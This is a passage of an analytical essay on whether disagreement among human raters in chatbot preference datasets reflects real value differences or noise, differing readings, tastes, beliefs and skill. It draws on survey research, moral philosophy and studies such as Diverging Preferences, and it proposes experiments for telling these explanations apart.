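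Conflicting values can also lead to perfectly consistent choices. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby gain a new reason to keep choosing it. If half the raters committed to frankness and half to gentleness, τ would be 1, even though they had all judged the replies the same way at first. Whether they now have different values is partly a matter of definition. They would keep choosing differently, but each could still regard the other choice as reasonable.

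### Converse and the case for non-attitudes

Political scientists have argued for six decades about whether people who change their answers had opinions in the first place. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used data from a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

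Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third as accurately as answers from the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the older answers should have been less accurate predictors. For instance, a correlation of 0.4 between successive interviews would have fallen to about 0.16 between the first and the third.

Converse inferred that the public contained two groups, one with firm opinions and one that answered at random. If 30% of people have firm opinions and the other 70% guess, 65% will take the same side both times they are asked (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). This "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which he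 attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed their minds.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) proposed a model that allowed for vagueness in the questions and answer categories. When he applied it to the earlier data, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions rather than to the people answering them.

A simplified calculation shows why the dispute was hard to settle. Suppose everyone has a firm opinion, the two sides are equally large, and vague wording leads people to report their real side only 77% of the time. The results would look much like Converse's.

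| | 30% firm, 70% guessing | Everyone firm, 77% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% |

The figures in the second row match for a mathematical reason. When a person answers a two-sided question three times, either all three answers match or exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the three-interview rate follows from the two-interview rate. On a question with lopsided opinion, the third answers of people who switched between the first two interviews would split evenly if they were guessing and lean toward the majority side if they had firm opinions. A fourth interview would also help tell the two apart, but the difference is only 3 points.

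Converse had anticipated the objection that the questions were bad. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. He thought a question these people could answer consistently was not simply a bad question. But people who follow an issue may also find it easier to work out what a vague question means, so their stability doesn't show that everyone else was guessing.

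### Averaging many questions

If noise causes the instability, averaging a person's answers to many questions about the same issue should cancel some of the noise. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, did this for broad areas such as government involvement in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and their stability rose with the number of questions.

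The size of the effect depends on how closely the questions are related. If single answers correlate at r and all measure one unchanging attitude with independent errors, the average of k answers has a correlation over time of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.4, averaging ten questions raises the correlation to 0.87.

This is strong evidence against the idea that most people have no political attitudes at all, but it doesn't show that they have a settled view on each question. A rater might choose the gentler reply at random 60% of the time on every pair. If she sees the same pair twice, she will make the same choice only 52% of the time, barely more often than someone flipping a coin. Across 100 pairs, though, her share of gentle choices will usually fall between 50% and 70%, compared with 30% to 50% for a rater with the opposite leaning.

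In a population split equally between the two groups, τ on each pair is only 0.04, even though the groups differ in a lasting way. Nearly random answers to single pairs therefore don't rule out differences between people. Those differences may appear only when researchers look at many related choices by the same person.

### Unstable answers to clear questions

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both traditional explanations as the main cause. In most of their surveys, people chose between two hypothetical political candidates, each described by a list of attributes, and saw the same pair again after a few others. This is much closer to a preference pair than an interview question repeated after two years, and people had little time to change their minds. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched, so self-agreement was 77%. If chatbot raters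 were equally consistent and agreed with each other 73% of the time, lasting differences between them could account for only 4 points of disagreement.

Jenke and King ran four randomized experiments to test whether vague questions explain the switching, comparing older election-survey questions with improved versions. None of the improvements significantly changed how often people switched. In another experiment, they removed most of the uncertainty about what to prefer by telling people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing A was the best policy, but 45% of people didn't. Jenke and King conclude that randomness is intrinsic to human decisions.

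The experiment is good evidence that people vary their choices even when they know which option is more likely to be better, but it is less clear that the same habit explains the switching in the other surveys, where nobody gave them odds. Some of the other results also seem to fit Achen's explanation. Almost nobody switched on a question about gender, but 53% did on a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Part of that difference comes from the number of options, since people guessing evenly among seven points would switch 86% of the time. Jenke and King attribute the rest to complexity and recommend simpler questions, but it is hard to tell a complex question from a vague one.

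Attention also mattered. People who spent about two seconds on a choice switched half the time, as they would if they were guessing. The switching rate fell to 22% at around ten seconds and then levelled off.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer an explanation closer to the conflict between frankness and kindness. They argue that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to whichever come to mind. Jenke and King tested this by asking the same question before both showings. This should have brought the same considerations to mind and made answers more consistent, but it made almost no difference. The result counts against the idea that the previous question causes much of the switching, but other things, such as wandering thoughts, could still bring different considerations to mind.

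### Preferences formed on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a 1971 finding by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein that people would choose option A over option B directly but give B the higher number when rating the two on a scale. Framing has similar effects, since people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is presented as a 10% death rate.

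These reversals differ from noise because they follow a pattern. A rater might always choose the gentle reply when she sees both together, because the frank one looks harsh beside it, but always score the frank reply higher for helpfulness when she sees each one alone. High self-agreement therefore shows that a rater responds consistently to the same presentation, but she may still have no preference that holds across presentations. To find out, researchers would have to change the format or wording while keeping the replies the same.

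A constructed preference can still be informative because it can reflect a leaning, whereas a rater with a non-attitude has none. For example, a rater who chooses the gentle reply in 75% of the settings where researchers show it to her leans at least weakly toward it.

### Accepting more than one response

*Hidden Consensus* drops the forced choice. Twenty participants in Malaysia judged AI responses to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt's three responses and could mark any number of them as acceptable. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. The paper calls the additional majority-backed responses "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the winner would discard them.

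If this is right, some apparent disagreement in preference data comes from making people choose between responses they would all accept. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Two raters who had to choose might pick different years even though each would accept either one.

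But the 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, a response would win at least two of three votes 72% of the time:

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

The same calculation for three responses gives an 80% chance that at least two reach that threshold. So *Hidden Consensus* shows that participants were willing to accept many responses, but its headline result is not evidence that they agreed on which ones.

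The paper's check against indiscriminate acceptance has the same weakness. Between 71% and 100% of each participant's acceptances went to responses that most participants accepted. But when one participant accepts a response, only one of the other two needs to accept it to make a majority, and at a 65% acceptance rate this would happen by chance 88% of the time. A better measure would be how often two participants gave the same verdict on the same response, compared with the 54% expected by chance.

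The instructions said that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected, which may also have encouraged participants to accept more. Because nobody made forced choices, the study can't show how many disagreements the freer format would remove.

Even strong evidence that raters agree on which replies are acceptable would not show that they prefer the same one. Two raters may accept both replies about cancer, while one would always rather receive the frank reply and the other the gentle one. Their preferences differ, but a chatbot could give either reply without offending them. Their acceptance of both replies weakens the practical conclusion that no single model could serve them both more than it weakens the claim that their values differ.

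Researchers could ask the same raters to choose between two responses and to say whether each is acceptable, then count how many opposite choices come from raters who accept both. A rater who slightly prefers a gentle reply to a frank one makes the same forced choice as a rater who rejects the frank reply as cruel, but only the second strongly objects to the frank reply.

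## Stable disagreement that is not about values

Suppose two raters judge the replies about cancer every month for a year. One always picks the frank reply and the other the gentle one. Neither is guessing or changing her mind, so their disagreement is stable. They may still care about the same things to the same degree.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes several attempts to classify the causes of disagreement. In one, Sandri and colleagues (2023) traced disagreements about offensive language to sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was dominant. Careless errors mostly show up as inconsistent answers when raters judge a pair again, but an ambiguous question can divide the same raters indefinitely. The "subjectivity" category can also include differences in taste and belief as well as in values.

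### Different readings of the task

One user in the HelpSteer2 dataset told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. In one response, the model describes itself as robust and scalable, and in the other, it imitates the server's command line and waits for input. A rater who thinks the user wants a speech in character will prefer the first response, and a rater who thinks the user wants to practise typing commands will prefer the second. Both raters want the model to do what the user asked, but they disagree about what the user was asking for.

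Raters can also read the researchers' instructions differently. Psychologists distinguish between a construct, which is what they want to measure, and an indicator, such as the question they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for everyone:

P(answer | attitude, group) = P(answer | attitude)

People with the same attitude should have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this idea to preference data. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The first two might judge the replies about cancer as follows.

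| Question | Rater who reads "helpful" as informative | Rater who reads "helpful" as supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful? | Frank | Gentle |
| Which reply is more informative? | Frank | Frank |
| Which reply is more supportive? | Gentle | Gentle |

These raters agree about what each reply offers, and they may also agree about how much a frightened person needs information and comfort. Each sticks to her own reading of the question, so she gives the same answer every time. Repeating the pair would show that her preference is settled, but it can't show that she is answering the question the researchers meant to ask.

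Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for this problem, including interviews about how raters understand the criteria and differential item functioning analysis. This analysis matches people who give similar answers overall and tests whether their groups still differ on particular questions. If two groups chose alike on coding and history prompts but split on prompts about illness and grief, they might understand "helpful" differently when a user is upset, or they might disagree about how a chatbot should treat upset people. The analysis would show researchers where the groups differ but not why. If the groups read "helpful" differently on every pair, researchers would have no unaffected pairs on which to match them.

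When people have understood a question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question. But clarifying the instructions can mislead as a test of whether people read the question differently. If researchers announce that "helpful" means informative, both raters will pick the frank reply, even if the second rater had picked the gentle one because she believes chatbots should comfort people. She would now be applying the researchers' standard instead of her own. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people weigh the trade-offs within "helpfulness" according to their values, so a difference in reading may itself reflect a difference in values. It would be better to ask which reply a chatbot ought to give this user. That question makes clear whose standard to apply and lets raters weigh the trade-offs themselves.

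### Beliefs and skill

Another user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other suggests some methods. Suppose two raters care equally about animals, but one believes that a light tap teaches a dog without harming it and the other believes that it makes dogs fearful. They will choose differently as long as they hold those beliefs, and better evidence about dogs could lead them to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) similarly describes people who disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects.

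Some raters are also better than others at spotting mistakes. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a group of integers. In one response, the model recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Raters who know number theory will notice the mistake every time, while others may consistently miss it. If half the raters always reject this response because it is wrong, and half always prefer it because it looks thorough, τ is 1, the maximum, even though all of them want correct answers.

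Screening raters doesn't remove these differences. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares people with language models at marking errors and other features in texts. The researchers checked 108 human annotations of computer-generated text themselves and concluded that the task is hard even for people, and that crowd workers vary in quality even after passing a qualification task. Some of that variation may be noise, since a worker who misses an error today might catch it tomorrow.

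A rater can also miss an error by skimming, but de Langis and colleagues, who tracked how people read preference pairs, did not find more disagreement among people who read less of a response.

### Favoring one side

The position habits described earlier can also make disagreement look stable. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, developed a way to detect them in crowdsourced comparisons. They model a rater's answer as

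answer = (score of left item − score of right item) + γ + noise

where everyone shares the scores and γ is the rater's own lean toward the left. For most raters γ should be zero.

The method flagged 17 raters when it was applied to comparisons of people's ages. One had chosen the left-hand side all 63 times, and another had chosen the right-hand side all 30 times. These two would disagree on every pair shown to both with the same left-right placement, although values have no bearing on which of two people is older.

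Other raters judge clear cases normally and click their favorite side only when they are tired or can't decide. This habit is harder to notice because their answers to easy pairs look fine.

By contrast, a habit that all raters share increases agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favored the second response on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters were more impressed by what they read last. If raters all lean toward the second response, they will agree more often for a reason that has nothing to do with values.

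### The causes of disagreement in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to find out why preference raters disagree. It covers two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

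The study's rule for divergence leaves out pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By that rule, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was low in both datasets, at 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

The 39% figure counts every pair on which at least one of the four raters dissented, so any two raters disagree less often than that. Suppose all raters have the same values and each picks the better response 85% of the time. Two of them would agree on about 75% of pairs, but all four would agree on only 52% (0.85⁴ + 0.15⁴). Noise could therefore split the raters on 48% of pairs, before removing pairs with only slight preferences.

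Converting scores to preferences may also have lowered kappa in HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.489, before any filtering, for raters who chose directly between responses, but it used a different scale, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The researchers examined 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes.

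| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | The PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
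| Errors in a response | The Sieve of Eratosthenes | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to challenge the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, one refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
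| Capabilities | An attempt to solve a garbled sum, or a statement that it can't be done | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and that more than 75% are influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. They think this challenges the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

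Even if the categories are accurate, they give limited support to the claim that raters' values differ. Raters can disagree on an underspecified task because they interpret it differently, and on a flawed response because only some of them noticed the flaw. The researchers mention earlier work in which people's judgements of whether a response was correct almost perfectly matched their judgements of its overall quality. That suggests most raters care about correctness, though people may also assume that a response they like is correct.

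Disputes over refusals are better candidates for disagreement about values. Someone who wants a model to help design the video game may care more about creative freedom than someone who wants it to refuse. But these disputes account for only about one disputed pair in twenty. How often refusals come up also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset built to test harmlessness, which may explain why safety and competing refusals are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

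### Causes inferred from the text

The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the prompts and responses. Their own agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Even perfect agreement would show only that they noticed the same differences between the responses, and those differences may not have affected the raters' choices.

The classification covered only disputed pairs, so it doesn't show how often the same differences occur when raters agree. If responses differed greatly in length on 40% of undisputed pairs, the 38% figure for verbosity on disputed pairs would give no reason to think that length causes disagreement. The samples were also small. Even with all 150 pairs from a dataset, a share of 38% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

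The error category, at 14% and 24%, covers mistakes in the responses, such as false statements and garbled output, not mistakes by raters. A rater might skim the two answers about necklaces and click the wrong one even if neither contains an error, and the researchers might well attribute the disagreement to verbosity. So these figures don't set an upper limit on how much disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, although Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite the study for such an estimate.

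The more serious problem is that the analysis used no repeated judgements, so it cannot separate noise from lasting preferences. A rater torn between a short answer and a detailed one might choose differently next week. Her disagreement with a colleague would then be noise, even if length was what made the choice hard. The categories describe what raters may have been weighing, but they don't show whether a rater would make the same choice again.

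Other results in the study suggest that many disputed pairs aren't near-ties. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the pairs and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Raters' verdicts | Winner declared, MultiPref | Winner declared, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences in opposite directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

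The automated judge picked a winner about as often on the most sharply disputed pairs as on those where raters agreed. If the disputed responses had been almost equally good, we would expect more ties. But some raters may have missed an error that made one response clearly worse, and an automated judge has its own biases.

The researchers also trained reward models to predict how much raters would disagree. The best of these models ranked a sharply disputed pair above another pair about 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement is therefore not entirely random across pairs. Differing values could make it predictable, but so could confusing prompts, hard-to-spot errors, or a difference in length that leaves each rater undecided.

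None of these results shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and the 75% figure is not an estimate of it. Researchers could check the proposed causes against the justifications that raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote for their choices. They could also test whether a rater's apparent taste for short answers carries over to other pairs. MultiPref's 189 raters judged about 225 examples each, which should be enough to detect a strong taste.

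### Is a taste for brevity a value?

Suppose some raters consistently prefer a 53-word answer about necklaces to a 356-word one. They seem to think brevity matters more than other raters do, which would make this a value difference. They might have good reasons, since long answers can bury the main point and take time to read, which someone who reads dozens of them a day could reasonably resent. A model trained to satisfy a majority who like long answers will also serve these raters badly, whether or not we call their preference a value.

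A rater may prefer short answers simply as a matter of taste, without thinking that her colleagues are mistaken or that other users would be better off with less detail. *Diverging Preferences* describes disagreements about style as coming mainly from "an individual's tastes rather than content". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* counts both values and tastes as "genuine preference", so a choice that passes all its consistency tests could reflect either one.

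Distinguishing tastes from values by whether somebody has to be wrong would depend on a disputed theory of morality. Philosophers call a dispute in which nobody has to be wrong a faultless disagreement. Disputes about taste seem to fit this description, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some relativists think moral disagreements can be faultless too.

A more practical test is to ask raters to choose for somebody else. If a rater picks the short answer for herself but the long one for a user who has asked for detail, her preference looks like a taste. If she thinks models should generally be brief because rambling is disrespectful to readers, she is making a claim about what matters. Many people will fall in between, and ordinary preference data can't separate the two kinds of preference if the instructions don't specify whether raters should choose for themselves or for the user.

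Values can reasonably be defined to include or exclude tastes, but including them makes the argument from low agreement less interesting. People unsurprisingly like answers of different lengths, and a length setting could satisfy most of them. A setting for each user would be a much worse way to resolve a dispute about whether a model should help with a dangerous request, because the consequences may affect other people.

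### Fundamental moral disagreement

Moral philosophers also have to decide which disagreements are really about values when they debate moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Critics argue that if people could discover such facts, moral inquiry should gradually lead them to agree, yet many disagreements persist. Realists reply that these disagreements often have ordinary causes, such as ignorance or self-interest.

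*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) distinguishes superficial from fundamental disagreement. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain once everyone was rational, impartial and informed about all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "radical" disagreement.

In a study published in 1954, the philosopher Richard Brandt looked among the Hopi people of the American Southwest for a moral disagreement that did not stem from different factual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt tried to trace this attitude to a difference in factual belief, but his informants did not believe that animals feel no pain or that they are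 rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

Michele Moody-Adams objected that words and actions take their meaning from the culture around them, so we can't be sure that people from different cultures are talking about the same thing. This is close to the problem of measurement invariance. According to the encyclopedia, the objection is too pessimistic because careful observation and interviews can establish real differences. The encyclopedia adds that if Moody-Adams were right, nobody could use such evidence to show that people fundamentally agree, either.

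In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias drew on an experiment that tested factual beliefs more directly. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities didn't know who the murderer was, but a riot would kill many people unless they punished someone immediately, so they framed an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right.

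The researchers also asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Doris and Plakias saw no reason to think that either group was irrational, and argued that the students could count as impartial because the case was hypothetical. They concluded that the disagreement would probably survive in ideal conditions, but acknowledged that they had not ruled out every other explanation.

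*Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) disputes the claim about impartiality, arguing that answers to cases like this one show partiality and other defects that ideal judges would not have. Someone asked about an imaginary town may not set aside real-life loyalties.

Fitzpatrick points out that the two groups also agreed about much of the case. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about his liberty as well. Both groups may have valued liberty and social harmony but weighed them differently. That would make the disagreement less threatening to moral realism, but it would still be a value difference for the purposes of preference data, because the groups would disagree about how much each good matters.

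Fitzpatrick's main reply is that everyday moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions, which people might revise if they thought them through carefully. This probably applies even more to raters who judge one pair after another. But a developer doesn't need to know whether raters would agree after years of reflection, because the model has to serve them now. If raters have thought about a choice as much as they ordinarily would and still weigh things differently, their current values differ. The philosophers' test is therefore stricter than necessary for claims about preference data.

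However, the factual questions in the experiment are worth borrowing. Researchers could show raters the two responses about the video game and ask whether the ideas in one of them could help someone plan a real attack. If the raters who prefer the refusal say yes and the others say no, both groups may care equally about preventing violence and about video games.

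## What pattern of disagreement would count as evidence

Asking raters about the facts can rule out factual disagreement as the reason their preferences differ, but noise, near-ties, different readings of the task and tastes in length could also explain the disagreement without a difference in values. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when that hypothesis is true than when its rivals are. Philosophers and statisticians call this the law of likelihood. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases the philosopher Ian Hacking's version, in which data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio of their likelihoods is greater than 1.

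Suppose we initially give each of four explanations for the disagreement in a dataset a 25% probability. The table shows made-up probabilities for two results under each explanation. The first result is an agreement rate near 73%. The second is a fuller pattern, in which raters repeat their choices, choose the same way on new pairs, and keep doing both after researchers clarify the task and match the length of the responses.

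| Explanation | Chance of agreement near 73% | Chance of the fuller pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Differing values | 30% | 60% |
| Noise | 25% | 1% |
| Differing tastes in length | 25% | 4% |
| Different readings of the task | 25% | 10% |
| Probability of differing values after the result | 29% | 80% |

The last row is the figure for differing values divided by the total for all four explanations (30/105 and 60/75). The agreement rate raises the probability of differing values only from 25% to 29%, because that rate is almost as likely under the other explanations. The fuller pattern is 12 times as likely under differing values as under the other three explanations on average, while the agreement rate is only 1.2 times as likely.

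Nobody knows the real percentages, and Hacking himself later doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. But within one study, a result that several explanations predict equally well does little to help us choose between them.

### Five results to look for

| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree with each other more than with themselves | Noise alone | Any lasting difference, including skill, beliefs and readings of the task |
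| Raters hold strong preferences in opposite directions | Near-ties, or differences in care alone | Missed errors, different beliefs or readings |
| A rater's choices predict her choices on new pairs with the same trade-off | A reaction to one detail in one pair, or memory of an earlier answer | General habits, such as choosing long responses |
| Choices track values that researchers measured separately | Habits unrelated to values | Beliefs that tend to accompany those values |
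| The split survives a clearer task, supplied facts, and matched length and style | Different readings, ignorance of the facts, tastes in presentation | Facts that raters reject, or features that researchers failed to match |

The first result requires repeated judgements, since the gap between the two disagreement rates is half of τ, and adding more raters is not a substitute. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels for Arabic text, cites earlier work in which disagreement about whether one sentence implies another persisted as researchers collected more ratings. Such persistence doesn't rule out guessing, because if everyone guesses on a pair, the ratings will split about evenly however many raters there are.

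Strong, opposite preferences from two raters are also more convincing if each rater makes the same strong choice again. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, so a single strong vote for each response could easily be noise. Repetition would help to separate real opposition from a mixture of careful and careless raters, since careless raters who share the careful raters' values seldom keep strongly preferring the worse response.

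Testing raters on new pairs helps because a rater can make the same choice repeatedly for a trivial reason. A rater who always picks the frank reply about cancer may just dislike one sentence in the gentle reply. If she also picks frank replies about a failed exam and a rejected novel, that explanation becomes much less plausible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists coherence with related attitudes as one mark of a genuine preference, along with stability over time, robustness to wording and the ability to predict behavior.

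*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to connect judgements with separately measured values. Its 681 participants rated how similar a chatbot's responses were to their own thoughts, then completed a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The 520 responses and ten values gave 5,200 possible correlations, of which the researchers kept the 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

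About 46 people rated each response. With samples of that size, roughly 220 correlations would pass by chance even if the ratings had nothing to do with values. The total suggests a real connection between ratings and values, but many of the individual correlations may be flukes. A study of preference pairs should state in advance which value should predict which choice. It should also use choices rather than ratings where possible, because people who give high numbers on every scale can create a correlation between two questionnaires.

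Researchers can test whether raters understand the task differently by collecting judgements before and after clarifying it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" and compares evaluators' preferences between responses with and without follow-up questions and answers that supply context. If raters stop disagreeing when they learn more about the user, their disagreement probably came partly from different guesses about the user.

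Adding context can hide a difference in values, just as clearer instructions can. The context should include the user's situation but not how she wants the chatbot to balance candor and comfort.

Raters may not believe the facts they are given. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) summarizes psychological research on why people reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They may weigh it differently or have different ideas about how it arose. Researchers who give raters a fact should therefore ask afterwards whether they accept it.

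### Predicting choices and finding groups

Held-out prediction means setting aside some of a rater's choices, fitting a model to the rest, and checking how often the model predicts the ones set aside. A model that always picks the popular response may do well without using any information about the individual rater. We can conclude that raters differ only if a model fitted to a rater's own choices predicts the held-out ones better than a model fitted to other people's choices.

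*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 32 trained annotators, who could choose either response or stay neutral. The researchers gave language models up to eight example judgements and asked the models to predict an annotator's judgements on other pairs. On helpfulness pairs, the predictions were right 51.5% of the time when the examples came from the same annotator and 47.1% when they came from other annotators. On harmlessness pairs, the figures were 47.7% and 45.0%.

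The models may have predicted answers on new pairs partly by learning how readily each annotator commits to a preference, rather than what the annotator values. Their predictions were not significantly better than guessing each annotator's most frequent answer. Among the ten people who judged both kinds of pair, those who often chose "neutral" on one kind also tended to do so on the other (r = 0.73). Scores out of 100 can create a similar problem, since *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use such scales differently. A model could predict some annotators' scores well just by learning that they score everything high.

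He and colleagues put most weight on pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The models gave the annotator's exact answer on about 36% of these pairs, whereas a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong. But picking one of the three answers at random would be right 33% of the time, so this is only slight evidence that the models captured the annotators' individual views.

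Noise also limits how accurately any model can predict a rater's choices. If a rater makes the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, even a perfect model of her preferences could predict at most 89% of her choices. He et al. acknowledge that they have no repeated judgements from which to estimate this limit.

A latent-class model uses raters' choices to look for unlabeled groups. It assumes each rater belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own probability of choosing each response. The computer starts with a guess about the groups and estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each one. It then re-estimates the groups' preferences and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

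Suppose one group picks the frank reply over the gentle one 80% of the time, and an equally large group picks it 20% of the time. A single frank choice gives odds of 4 to 1 that the rater belongs to the first group. Two frank choices out of three give the same odds, because the gentle choice cancels one of the frank ones. Seven out of ten raise the odds to 256 to 1.

Many datasets have too few choices per person for this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points out that a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The problem is worse if a dataset doesn't record who made each choice because, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes, infinitely many mixtures of raters could produce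 the same vote shares.

Researchers may also find groups because they built their model to find them. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for personalizing reward models, sets the number of groups in advance. A model with two groups will divide people in two even if the weight people give to candor follows a single bell curve. The two groups are more credible if the model predicts held-out choices better than both a model with one group and a model in which preferences vary continuously.

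Even when there is good evidence that raters fall into groups, the groups may differ in something other than values. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends looking for hidden user types, but it also lists expertise among the factors that may drive people's judgements. A model could easily group raters by whether they spot errors.

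Anthropologists use cultural consensus analysis to test whether people share one body of knowledge. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* uses it to study ideas about food. The method starts with the agreement between every two respondents and breaks this down into underlying patterns. If the largest pattern is at least three times the size of the next, researchers infer that people share a cultural model.

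This rule could badly mislead if applied to preference pairs. Two camps that made opposite choices every time would pass it, because a single pattern, which one camp follows and the other reverses, would explain all their choices. The warning sign would be negative "competence" scores in one camp. These scores measure how closely each person matches the shared model, and they should lie between 0 and 1.

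### An experiment on candor and comfort

Suppose researchers want to know whether raters value candor and comfort differently when a chatbot has to give bad news. Asking people what they want would not settle this, because many want both. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), truth was the most common request, though people defined it differently. Many also asked for AI that was friendly or kind. The two goals are often compatible, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism.

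The researchers therefore write pairs in which the more candid reply is less comforting. Both replies contain the same facts, but the frank one opens with the bad news, while the gentle one opens with sympathy and softens what follows. Two hundred raters each judge 50 of these pairs, on subjects such as test results, rejected manuscripts and failing businesses.

In 25 of the pairs, the gentle reply is 100 words longer. In the other 25, the replies match in length and layout, so they differ only in candor and comfort. The researchers randomize the left-right order every time, and each rater judges ten pairs of each kind again a week later. The total is 14,000 judgements, which would cost $7,000 at 50 cents each.

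Consider three invented populations:

- Shared values with noise: everyone leans slightly toward comfort and picks the gentle reply 58% of the time.
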